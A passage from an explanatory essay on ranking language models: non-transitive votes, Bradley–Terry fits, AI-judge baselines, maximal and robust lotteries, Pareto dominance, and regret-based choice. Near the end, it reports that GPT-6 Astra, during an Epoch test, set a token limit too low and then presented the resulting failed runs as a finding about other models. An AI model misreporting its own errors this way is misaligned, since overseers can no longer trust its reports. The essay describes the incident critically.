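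This is good evidence that the votes break the additivity rule, but not that users' preferences form cycles. More decisive votes between related models could produce the same result. Pooling different prompts and voters could too, as Xing acknowledges. The evidence was also weaker when ties counted as half-wins (p = 0.06).

### Why a search finds false cycles

Looking for cycles one triple at a time is less reliable. If three models are equally good, chance decides which model wins the majority in each pair. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will form one by chance. Twenty equally good models make 1,140 triples, of which about 285 would look like cycles. The 129 models in Bakshi and colleagues' data make 349,504 triples. Most of these include models of clearly different strength, but the rest could still produce many false cycles.

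Small groups of voters can also produce real cycles by chance. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of at least one cycle when voters' rankings are random. For n options, it is

1 − (17/18)^(n/3)

with n/3 rounded down. This gives at least 44% for 30 options and 85% for 100. Real voters agree much more than random ones, but the formula shows why finding one cycle among many models is weak evidence of a general pattern.

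*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance metrics as voters and searches every set of three metrics for three models whose majority preferences form a cycle. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The metrics included speed and answer length, on which a weak model can easily beat a strong one. The result shows that cycles are easy to find if one can choose both the models and the criteria, but it is weak evidence of how often users' votes form them.

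An operator can guard against false cycles by testing the direct votes for each pair of models and correcting for the number of pairs. Then, with 95% probability, every cycle formed by three passing results is real, no matter how many triples the operator searches. Few cycles on Arena would pass this test, because most pairs don't have enough direct votes.

### Do formulas that allow cycles predict votes better?

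If cycles are common, a formula that can represent them should predict new votes better than Bradley–Terry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, developed such a formula for reward models, which score individual answers and are used to train chatbots. In its simplest form, it gives each answer two numbers, u and v, instead of one:

log-odds(A over B) = u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B

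If v is 1 for every answer, this reduces to u_A − u_B, which is Bradley–Terry. Other values of v can produce cycles. For example, if three answers are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with u and v as coordinates, each beats the next about 70% of the time. Using more pairs of numbers allows more complicated patterns.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on datasets whose preferences they had arranged in cycles. In one, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful beat helpful, and helpful beat honest. Their formula predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry got between 50% and 63% right. This confirms that the formula can learn cycles, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur in real votes.

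On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the improvement was smaller. With the best of four sizes of the formula, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a language model of 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one of 8 billion. The gains don't necessarily come from modeling cycles, since the extra numbers may help a reward model represent answers better in other ways.

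Bakshi and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to Arena votes, with four extra numbers per language model, and compared its predictions with Bradley–Terry's on held-out votes. They held out a random fifth of the votes, then a fifth of the model pairs, then the most recent votes. Bradley–Terry's error was about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of the natural unit of information) per vote. None of the flexible formulas, including one like Ameli and colleagues', reduced this error by more than 0.2 millinats, and on held-out pairs they did worse than Bradley–Terry. The correction for related models reduced the error by about 1 millinat with only six extra numbers in total.

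This test would have detected widespread, strong cycles, but it might have missed weak cycles among a few models. In the three groups with inconsistent voters, where each majority is 53.3%, accounting for the cycle would reduce the error by only about 2.2 millinats per vote. If 5% of all votes were between such models, the average reduction across all votes would be 0.1 millinats. Xing's estimate of the total misfit is also small, at about 0.9 millinats per decisive vote after allowing for chance.

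Non-transitivity is therefore a weak argument for partial orders on human-vote leaderboards. Any cycles are probably weak and most likely to involve models of similar strength, and a partial order that allows for uncertainty already leaves many of those pairs unranked. The additivity rule clearly fails for related models, but this affects the odds much more than the order. Unresolved pairs and disagreement between users or tasks are stronger reasons to use partial orders.

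The exception is a pair of models whose direct votes reliably contradict their scores, as with A and B in Xing's example. An operator can check for such pairs by comparing the scores with the direct votes, and leave the two models unranked relative to each other.

### AI judges

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an AI judge instead of voters. To save money, they compare each model with one fixed baseline model instead of with every other model. The ranking can be trusted only if a different baseline would give nearly the same order.

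Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 20 models and two judges from OpenAI. They chose sets of three models and measured how often the judge's preferences on a single prompt were non-transitive:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
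| Two similar, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was high throughout, not far below the 25% that coin flips would give.

One cause of the cycles was the order of the answers. Both judges often changed their preference when the same two answers were swapped. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, this affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. Xu and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference, so order wasn't the only cause. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but made cycles more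 common.

These cycles almost disappeared when the researchers averaged over prompts. The overall win rates of the 20 models contained no cycles when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a few when each comparison used one random order.

The additivity rule still failed. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models under test, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too, but it did so 72% of the time. Such differences can change a ranking based on a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank with every baseline. Chance must explain some of these changes, because a few prompts can be enough to make closely matched models swap places.

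Comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley–Terry gave a ranking somewhat closer to Arena's than AlpacaEval's ranking was. With a correction for answer length, it disagreed with Arena on 13 of the 190 pairs of models, while AlpacaEval's ranking disagreed on 17.

Newer judges have the same problem with baselines. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues collected about 866,000 verdicts from five judges on 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard. They compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking based on all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, reversed about 5 of the 231 pairs, and the worst, OpenAI's o3, reversed about 21.

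This difference can arise without cycles. When o3, the strongest model in the set, was the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help compare the others. Very weak baselines lose too often to distinguish the other models, so models from the middle of the field work best. Even with one of those, 750 prompts may be too few to separate close models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a 55–45 preference between two models through a baseline takes at least 1,000 prompts, and nearly 1,400 if the baseline is o3.

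The case for partial orders is thus stronger on leaderboards that use an AI judge with a single baseline, mainly because the choice of baseline affects the ranking. An operator could use several baselines from the middle of the field and rank one model above another only if it ranks higher with every baseline. If a capable judge compares every pair of models, seeing their answers in both orders, non-transitivity adds little to the case, just as with human votes. It matters more when the judge ranks several answers to one prompt, because the cycles can't be removed by averaging over prompts.

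## What a leaderboard could report instead

Besides a partial order, a leaderboard operator could report a set of winners, a numbered list built by a different rule, or a separate list for every prompt. These methods can produce very different results from the same votes.

### One set of votes, several results

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. Within each group, the preferred model in any pair wins 80% of the votes, a margin of 0.6. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, and both to model 3. Spanish speakers also prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but they prefer 3 to 1, so their preferences form a cycle.

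Suppose that English speakers cast 40% of the votes and that every pair of models gets the same number. The pooled margins of 1 over 2 and of 2 over 3 are still 0.6, because the groups agree on them. The pooled margin of 1 over 3 is

0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.12

so model 3 beats model 1 by 56 to 44.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | – | 80% | 44% | 62% |
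| Model 2 | 20% | – | 80% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 56% | 20% | – | 38% |

When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their average win rate, which here gives the order 1, 2, 3. The fitted scores of neighboring models are 57 points apart, so the formula predicts that model 1 wins 66% of its votes against model 3, but it wins 44%.

A partial order based on what the groups agree on can also fail. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, so any partial order that includes both results must also put 1 above 3. But Spanish speakers prefer 3 to 1 by 80 to 20. Requiring every group to agree is guaranteed to give a partial order only if each group ranks the models consistently, and the Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. As with any cycle, the neutral choice is to leave all three models unranked. Fitting Bradley–Terry to each group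 first gives the same result, because each model wins half its votes among Spanish speakers, so all three tie.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. Imagine a game in which two players each name a model and a randomly chosen voter decides which model wins. A player who always names model 1 will lose more often than not to one who names model 3. A maximal lottery picks models at random, with probabilities chosen so that no opponent can win more than half the time. Such a lottery always exists, even if the votes form cycles.

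In the example, the lottery breaks even against each of the three models. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities, its margins are

against model 1: −0.6 p₂ + 0.12 p₃ = 0

against model 2: 0.6 p₁ − 0.6 p₃ = 0

against model 3: −0.12 p₁ + 0.6 p₂ = 0

The second line gives p₁ = p₃, and the first gives p₃ = 5p₂. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 5 : 1 : 5, or about 45%, 9% and 45%.

The models with a positive probability make up the set of winners. If one model beats every other in direct votes, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. Bradley–Terry may not rank such a model first. In Xing's example, it put B first although A beat both other models.

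A model with a higher probability isn't necessarily better. Model 3 has five times the probability of model 2, although four in five voters prefer model 2. Model 3 gets its share because it beats model 1. An operator could use the probabilities to divide users' requests among models, or publish only the set as a shortlist. The shortlist doesn't order the models outside it, which on Arena would be nearly all of them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* extends the method to a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the calculation on the remaining models. This produces tiers and has their drawbacks.

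Small changes in who votes can also change the lottery abruptly. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others and gets all the probability, but if they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each. Bradley–Terry is steadier, since it gives the order 1, 2, 3 for any mix that includes some English speakers.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate that any opponent could hold it to under any plausible mix of groups. If the mix could be anything, this means protecting the worst-off group. Two matchups limit what a lottery can achieve in the example:

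against model 1 among English speakers: 0.5 − 0.3 (p₂ + p₃)

against model 3 among Spanish speakers: 0.5 − 0.3 (p₁ − p₂)

Picking model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third gives a 40% win rate in both matchups, and at least 40% in all the others. No lottery can exceed 40% in both. To exceed it in the first, p₂ and p₃ must add up to less than a third. Then p₁ is more than two-thirds and p₂ is less than one-third, so p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than a third and the win rate in the second matchup falls below 40%.

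| Method | Kind of result | Result in the example | Lowest win rate in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Total order | 1, 2, 3 | 20%, using model 1 alone |
| Agreement between groups | Partial order | No pair ranked | – |
| Maximal lottery | Set of winners | 1 (45%), 2 (9%), 3 (45%) | 34% |
| Robust lottery | Set of winners | 1 (67%), 2 (33%) | 40% |

The robust lottery includes model 2 as protection against model 3, although both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 by 80 to 20. A company that serves many users could send a third of its requests to model 2 if it worries that a competitor will offer model 3 to Spanish speakers. But a person choosing one model has no reason to pick model 2 over model 1. A model can therefore be in the set of winners even if every group prefers another model to it, which couldn't happen at the top of a partial order.

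Khalaf and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If model A has a larger margin than model B against every opponent in every group, B gets no probability. This rule doesn't apply to model 2 because it does better than model 1 against model 3 among Spanish speakers. They also prove that a model that beats every other model in every group gets all the probability. A partial order based on direct votes would place that model first too.

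Robustness helps mainly when the mix of users could change a lot. If English speakers make up between 30% and 50% of users, the ordinary maximal lottery wins at least 47.3% against any opponent, and no lottery can guarantee more than 47.5%.

### What the lotteries found on Arena

Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to public Arena votes from 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, which allowed for any mix of the four languages, spread it over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust lottery had a higher win rate than the maximal lottery in the language where the maximal lottery did worst, and a modestly lower one where the maximal lottery did best.

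The evidence for these particular four models is thin. The 37,109 votes cover 253 pairs of models, and the 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts average about ten per pair. English voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 54 comparisons, while Polish, Russian and Chinese voters preferred Flash in 17, 10 and 5 comparisons. If two models were equally good in every language, all three smaller groups would differ from the English one by chance about one time in eight, and this pair showed the most disagreement of the 253. When the researchers resampled the votes, OpenAI's o3 also received some of the probability.

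However, spreading the probability did make the result less dependent on chance patterns in the votes. The maximal lottery's overall win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to calculate the lottery, while the robust lottery's was about 2 points lower.

The operator must decide how large a change in the mix to guard against. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for the share of the weight, ρ, that should be free to move between groups if the only worry is that the sample misstates their sizes:

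ρ = √(K/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

Here K is the number of groups, n is the number of votes and δ is the accepted chance of error. With four languages, 37,109 votes and a 5% chance of error, ρ is only about 2.5%. The four winners come from setting ρ to 100%, which allows for a user population made up entirely of Polish speakers. An operator might choose this setting out of fairness to each language, but sampling error doesn't justify it.

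Both lotteries also need direct votes on almost every pair. Khalaf and colleagues' definition gives a pair with no votes a margin of zero, as if the models had tied. A new model with no votes would then tie with every other model, and picking it every time would count as a maximal lottery. Restricting the calculation to 23 well-compared models avoids this but leaves out most of the leaderboard. Bradley–Terry can estimate the missing comparisons from shared opponents, if one score per model fits the votes.

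### Copies of a model

Lotteries have a clear advantage when a developer releases several near-identical versions of a model. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of model 1 to the example. Model 3 wins 56% of its votes against the copy, and model 2 wins only 20%. Model 3's average win rate rises from 38% to 44% and model 2's falls from 50% to 40%, so Bradley–Terry now ranks 3 above 2, even though model 2 still wins 80% of the direct votes between them.

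A maximal lottery splits model 1's 45% between the two copies and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Social choice theorists call this clone invariance. Khalaf and colleagues prove a stronger version for robust lotteries, in which the added models can also be inferior versions of the original, as long as they do no better than it against any opponent. Adding such models also doesn't affect how a partial order ranks the existing ones if it compares each pair only by the direct votes between them. It can change a partial order based on gaps between Bradley–Terry scores, as well as rank intervals calculated from those gaps.

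*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) links the effect of adding copies of models to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others. Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking when every pair has equal votes. In a public set of Arena votes on 55 models, adding copies of other models could lift a model by up to 15 places, though most models moved much less. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models reduced the largest gain to 8 places but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81.

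Clone invariance doesn't remove every incentive to submit copies. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry leaderboard can reward copies even if the formula describes the votes perfectly and all voters have the same preferences. Identical copies have finished several places apart on Arena purely by luck, and a developer with several entries can advertise the luckiest. The theorems about lotteries assume that copies have identical margins, which real copies won't have after a limited number of votes. A limit on the number of entries per developer would still be useful.

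### Different electorates with identical pairwise results

Every method so far starts from the share of voters, overall or in each known group, who prefer one model to another. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows what these shares can leave out by comparing two electorates that rank six models, a to f.

In the first electorate, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, users fall into ten equal groups with varied tastes. Half like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best, and everyone ranks f fourth.

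In both electorates, 60% of users prefer the model with the earlier letter in each of the 15 pairs. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f in both cases, and a maximal lottery picks a. A partial order based on the pooled votes gives the same complete ranking, since every majority is clear. But if users try the top three models, everyone in the second electorate will find a personal favourite among them, while 40% of users in the first will find only the three models they like least.

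The proposed remedy is a condition called local stability. For every k, at most 1/k of users may prefer any one model outside the top k to all the models in it. In the first electorate, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is above the one-third limit for a top three. Moving f to third place fixes this. The second electorate's list already meets the condition.

The result is still one ranking, possibly with ties, but a higher place doesn't always mean that most users prefer that model to the ones below it. For example, f is third and c is below it, even though 60% of users prefer c to f. The list works well for someone who plans to try several models from the top, but it would mislead someone who reads it as an order of quality. It has the same aim as a portfolio of rankings and doesn't require the operator to know the groups in advance.

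To build such a list, the algorithm selects models in rounds. It first picks a few that suit a large share of users, then finds users who are still poorly served and picks more models for them. It repeats this for longer and longer lists and joins them by placing each list's new models below the earlier ones.

This requires information that Arena's vote logs don't contain. The algorithm needs the same user to answer questions about several pairs, and it chooses later pairs based on earlier answers. The number of questions per user grows roughly in proportion to k. The algorithm also assumes that users have fixed preferences, but the same person may want different things from a model on different prompts.

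The proven guarantee is weak as well. For a full ranking, the limit on dissatisfied users is about 64/k instead of 1/k, which sets no limit for a top ten. The algorithm did much better in simulations. The researchers took the 20 leading models in the 2025 Arena votes and simulated users whose tastes followed the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. Bradley–Terry's ranking broke the condition for the top four and top five when users stayed close to their category's ranking, and for the top five when they varied more. It met the condition throughout with the most varied users, because no large group shared a complaint. The new algorithms met it in every case.

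### A ranking for each prompt

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) produce a separate ranking for each prompt instead of one list that suits many tastes. They start from a small language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each model on the leaderboard. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models, and the resulting system can rank models for a prompt that nobody has voted on.

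Prompt-to-Leaderboard is meant to rank models in narrow categories that have few votes. Requests for SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena prompts. The researchers estimate that a stable separate ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total to produce one for SQL. With Prompt-to-Leaderboard, combining the predictions for 100 to 250 prompts was enough to come close to the ranking from a category's own votes. The tests used Chinese and mathematics, which have plenty of votes to check against. Accuracy in rare categories is harder to establish because they have few votes for the same check.

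On 41,507 held-out votes, the prompt-specific scores predicted preferences better than a single leaderboard did. Their improvement over the single leaderboard was several times as large as the single leaderboard's improvement over guessing. The order of models therefore seems to depend on the prompt, which the smaller test with 3,325 comparisons couldn't show.

The researchers also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, the best of four versions reached first place on Arena with 1,389 points, against 1,364 for the best individual model it could choose. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes between the two. The researchers attribute part of that version's result to chance, but all four versions beat every individual model. When each system was scored on its weakest category, the router led by 51 points.

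For someone with a particular task, this is probably the most useful of the alternatives, since it recommends one model and adapts to the request. But it is still a total order, and it has no intervals to show whether the top two models on a prompt are distinguishable. It also assumes that each model has a single score on each prompt. In the two-language example, it would correctly rank the models 1, 2, 3 for English speakers, but if the Spanish speakers' cycle persisted on individual prompts, all three models would get equal scores on those prompts. The proof that the router is optimal also fails if preferences on a prompt are non-transitive.

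Arena's voters can declare both answers bad, and one version adds an imaginary bad model with a score of zero as a reference point. A model's score then indicates how likely its answer is to be acceptable, as well as how it compares with other models. All the other rankings here lack this reference point, so they could put a model first on a task that every model fails.

An operator could also turn the separate lists into a partial order by ranking model A above model B for a given use only if A scores higher on all the prompts typical of that use. This is close to Wang and colleagues' rule. A buyer with a file of past prompts could do the same privately.

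### Quality, price and other criteria

Even perfect knowledge of users' preferences leaves some models unranked once price or speed matters too. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Arena score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | $5 |
| B | 1,490 | $1 |
| C | 1,480 | $2 |

B is better and cheaper than C, so every buyer who cares about these two things should prefer it. A is better than both but costs more. Under Pareto dominance, one model ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This gives a partial order, which here ranks B above C and leaves A unranked against both. A and B, the models that no other model dominates, form the Pareto frontier.

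A weighted sum turns this into a total order, but the order depends on the weights. For a buyer who values a dollar at one point of score, the order is A, B, C. At five points it is B, A, C, and at ten it is B, C, A. Only the ranking of B above C is the same in all three. An operator who publishes the partial order lets each buyer choose their own weight.

Price can also be a constraint. Khalaf and colleagues calculate the best lottery for each average budget, and Frick and colleagues' router can do the same for each prompt, choosing at random between a cheap and an expensive model when that is the best use of the budget. In tests with seven models, the router scored higher than the single models at similar cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won the pooled lottery, cost $1.25 per million input tokens in Khalaf and colleagues' data, against $15 for Claude Opus 4. The pooled winner can't have lost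 to any model in direct votes, so for the average voter Gemini is at least as good as Opus and costs less. Opus joined the winners only when the lottery had to protect every language group.

Pareto dominance soon leaves too many models unranked as criteria are added. If 427 models' results on each criterion were unrelated to their results on the others, about 7 models would be undominated with two criteria, 23 with three and 55 with four. Better models often cost more, which makes the undominated group larger still.

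Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, get a smaller frontier without choosing weights. They illustrate their method with three classifiers (programs that sort data into categories), using accuracy and training speed on four data sets:

| Data set | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
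| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 is at least as good as C1 on every data set, so C1 drops out. C2 and C3 each do better on two data sets, so both stay on the Pareto frontier. But if the four data sets are equally likely, one can compare the two sets of results without matching them by data set. Three results are the same for both: 0.91 and 0.85 with fast training, and 0.75 with slow training. The fourth, also with slow training, is 0.99 for C3 and 0.96 for C2. C3 therefore has the better set of results, and only C3 remains.

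The general rule, generalized stochastic dominance, is that A ranks above B if

average of u(A's results) ≥ average of u(B's results) for every admissible u

with a strict advantage for at least one u. Here u is a way of valuing results. It is admissible if it never values a result less for being better on some criterion, and if it respects the sizes of differences on criteria where those sizes mean something. An accuracy gain from 0.7 to 0.9 is larger than one from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, but "slow", "medium" and "fast" have only an order. The rule leaves two models unranked when admissible valuations disagree about them. Jansen and colleagues prove that the resulting frontier is never larger than the Pareto frontier.

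The smaller frontier is right for someone who doesn't know which data set comes next, but someone who knows it will be the fourth should choose C2, which has an accuracy of 0.96 there, compared with 0.75 for C3. A leaderboard operator who uses this rule therefore has to first decide which mix of tasks the ranking is for, as with a pooled ranking.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied the rule to writing. For 50 prompts, they compared a human continuation with five produced by one language model using different methods of choosing the next word. They used an automatic quality score, whose differences are meaningful, and two co-authors' ratings on a five-point scale, for which they used only the order. A test at the 5% level placed the human texts on the frontier, meaning that none of the five methods dominated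 them. This is much weaker than showing that the human texts were better. The result would also have lost significance if more than one of the 50 prompts had come from a different population.

A membership test produces a set of candidates. To get a partial order, the operator has to test pairs of models, as *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) did for classifiers on 16 data sets. Either way, the operator has to measure each answer separately on each criterion. Arena's votes record only which of two answers a user preferred, so an operator would also have to collect ratings for accuracy, tone or safety.

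## What a forced ranking does to choosing, buying and training models

Someone who has to choose between two equally priced models today and cares only about average quality should take the one with the higher score. Even if its lead is well within the margin of error, it is probably the better model, and reporting the pair as unranked doesn't help them choose. If most people who consult a leaderboard are in this position, a numbered list serves them better than a partial order.

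### The argument for taking the higher score

The argument comes from economists who study how doctors should use medical trials. A doctor with results for two drugs has to prescribe something, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Manski (2019) argues in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* that Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory should replace hypothesis tests for such choices. A test limits how often doctors conclude that a difference exists when it doesn't, but it doesn't account for how much patients lose when doctors miss a real difference.

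Decision theory compares rules by their consequences. One measure is regret, the quality lost by not choosing the better option:

expected regret = true gap × chance of choosing the worse model

A mistake hardly matters if the gap is tiny, and it hardly ever happens if the gap is huge, so expected regret is largest somewhere in between. If the error in the gap follows a normal distribution, the worst cases are:

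| Rule for choosing between A and B | Worst expected regret, in standard errors of the gap | In points, if the gap is uncertain by ±8 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the higher score | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| Take the higher score if the lead is significant, otherwise toss a coin | 0.51 | 2.1 |
| Keep B unless A's lead is significant | 1.03 | 4.2 |

Jörg Stoye, another economist, proved in 2009 that when two treatments have equally large samples, no rule has a lower worst case than choosing the one with the higher average. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* applies the same reasoning to drug trials and finds that choosing by the higher average comes much closer to the best possible results than rules based on hypothesis tests.

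If model A leads model B by 5 ± 8 points on a leaderboard and we know nothing else about them, A is better with a probability of about 89%. A buyer who sticks with B because the pair is unresolved is therefore probably keeping the worse model. But the average loss is small, at most 4.2 points even for the worst rule in the table, or 0.6 percentage points of the vote.

The rule also requires the two scores to be about equally reliable. Suppose a new model scores 1,530 ± 25 after about 740 votes, and an established one scores 1,527 ± 3. If the true scores of comparable models average 1,500, with a standard deviation of 15, the new model's high score is probably partly luck. The best estimate of its true score is a weighted average of 1,500 and 1,530, or about 1,517. The established model's estimate stays at about 1,527. The established model is therefore the better choice for someone who cares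 only about average quality, even though the numbered list puts it second.

### When the second model costs half as much

Most buyers also care about something besides quality, such as price, speed or safety. Suppose again that A leads B by 5 ± 8 points, but B costs half as much. A buyer who follows the numbered list picks A, which is expected to win 50.7% of votes against B.

If the buyer needs a million answers a month, A costs $100,000 and B costs $50,000. Users would prefer A's answer to B's about 14,000 more times than the reverse, so the buyer pays about $3.50 for each extra win, compared with 10 cents for an answer from A. If A's lead is 13 points, the top of the interval, an extra win still costs about $1.30. If the true gap is at the bottom of the interval, B is better as well as cheaper.

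A partial order leaves A and B unranked, so the buyer compares prices and probably picks B. That is a sensible result, but it depends on how many votes have come in. With more votes, the lead might become 5 ± 3. The partial order would then place A above B, and a buyer who considers price only when quality is unresolved would pay double for the same 0.7 percentage points.

When models differ in price or switching between them costs money, a buyer's choice should depend on the size of the lead rather than its statistical significance. If rewriting prompts and retesting software would cost a company as much as a 10-point gain in quality is worth to it, the company should switch when its best estimate of the lead exceeds 10 points, whether or not the lead is significant. Requiring a minimum gap partly allows for this, but the right minimum differs between buyers.

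Using price as a tie-breaker can even make choices go round in circles, as the psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in 1969. Take three models, and suppose the leaderboard ranks two models only if they are more than 10 points apart:

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,514 | $4 |
| B | 1,507 | $2 |
| C | 1,500 | $1 |

The buyer takes B over A because neither ranks above the other and B is cheaper, and takes C over B for the same reason. But the buyer takes A over C because A ranks higher, so the choices form a circle. The buyer can avoid this by considering all three together and taking the cheapest model that no other ranks above, which is B. But if A's developer then withdraws A, the same rule switches the buyer from B to C, even though the buyer would not have chosen A.

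A buyer who has the scores, the intervals and the prices, and knows what a point of quality is worth, doesn't need any ranking. A partial order helps buyers who look only at ranks, because a lead too small to detect is often not worth paying extra for.

Such choices are common. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (Le Recul, 2026), a French comparison, found the two models tied at 53 points on the current version of an independent index. Other comparisons were still reporting a 66–61 win for Anthropic from an outdated version. The price per token was the same for both models, but the same task cost twice as much on one as on the other. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is no better than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

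An automatic router comes closest to meeting the conditions of the regret argument, because it chooses a model for each prompt and can switch with almost no effort. If all the models cost the same, it should use the model with the highest estimate.

### When the average hides the difference that matters

The regret argument also assumes that the score measures what the buyer wants. In a separate paper, Manski discusses "as-if optimization", which means fitting a statistical formula and then acting as though its estimates were exact. He argues for judging this practice by how it performs in every situation that might be real, including those where the formula is wrong. For a leaderboard, one such situation is that the buyer's tasks differ from the average voter's.

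Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines benchmark results, rather than votes, into one score per model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that picked the overall leader would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

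Both gaps are small. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for earlier models are several points wide, for example from 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An unchanged model's score can also change over time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1 on 23 October. A partial order might well leave the two models unranked relative to each other on both lists.

Epoch has also tested models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch tested their successors. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher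 than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tied on the index.

A buyer who took the tie on the index to mean the models were interchangeable would have had no reason to test both. Reporting the pair as unranked would have left open whether they were interchangeable.

If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 17-point average gap over 11 tasks is uncertain by about 17 points either way. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence that a company should try the leading models on its own work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at such work in general.

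It also shows that neither a total ranking nor a partial order can settle whether a company should automate a task, because neither indicates whether any model is good enough. None of the models met Epoch's standard for employees, so even the best couldn't take over the work. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra set an experiment's token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

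### Publishing the luckiest of several versions

A high score is a good reason to choose a model only if the developer didn't pick that score because it was high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena battles and found that some developers could test several versions privately, publish the best result and withdraw the rest. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025, plus 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 and academic labs had none. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

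Among equally good versions, the best of 10 scores is about 1.5 standard errors above the true value on average, and the best of 27 about 2. In points:

| Votes per version | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
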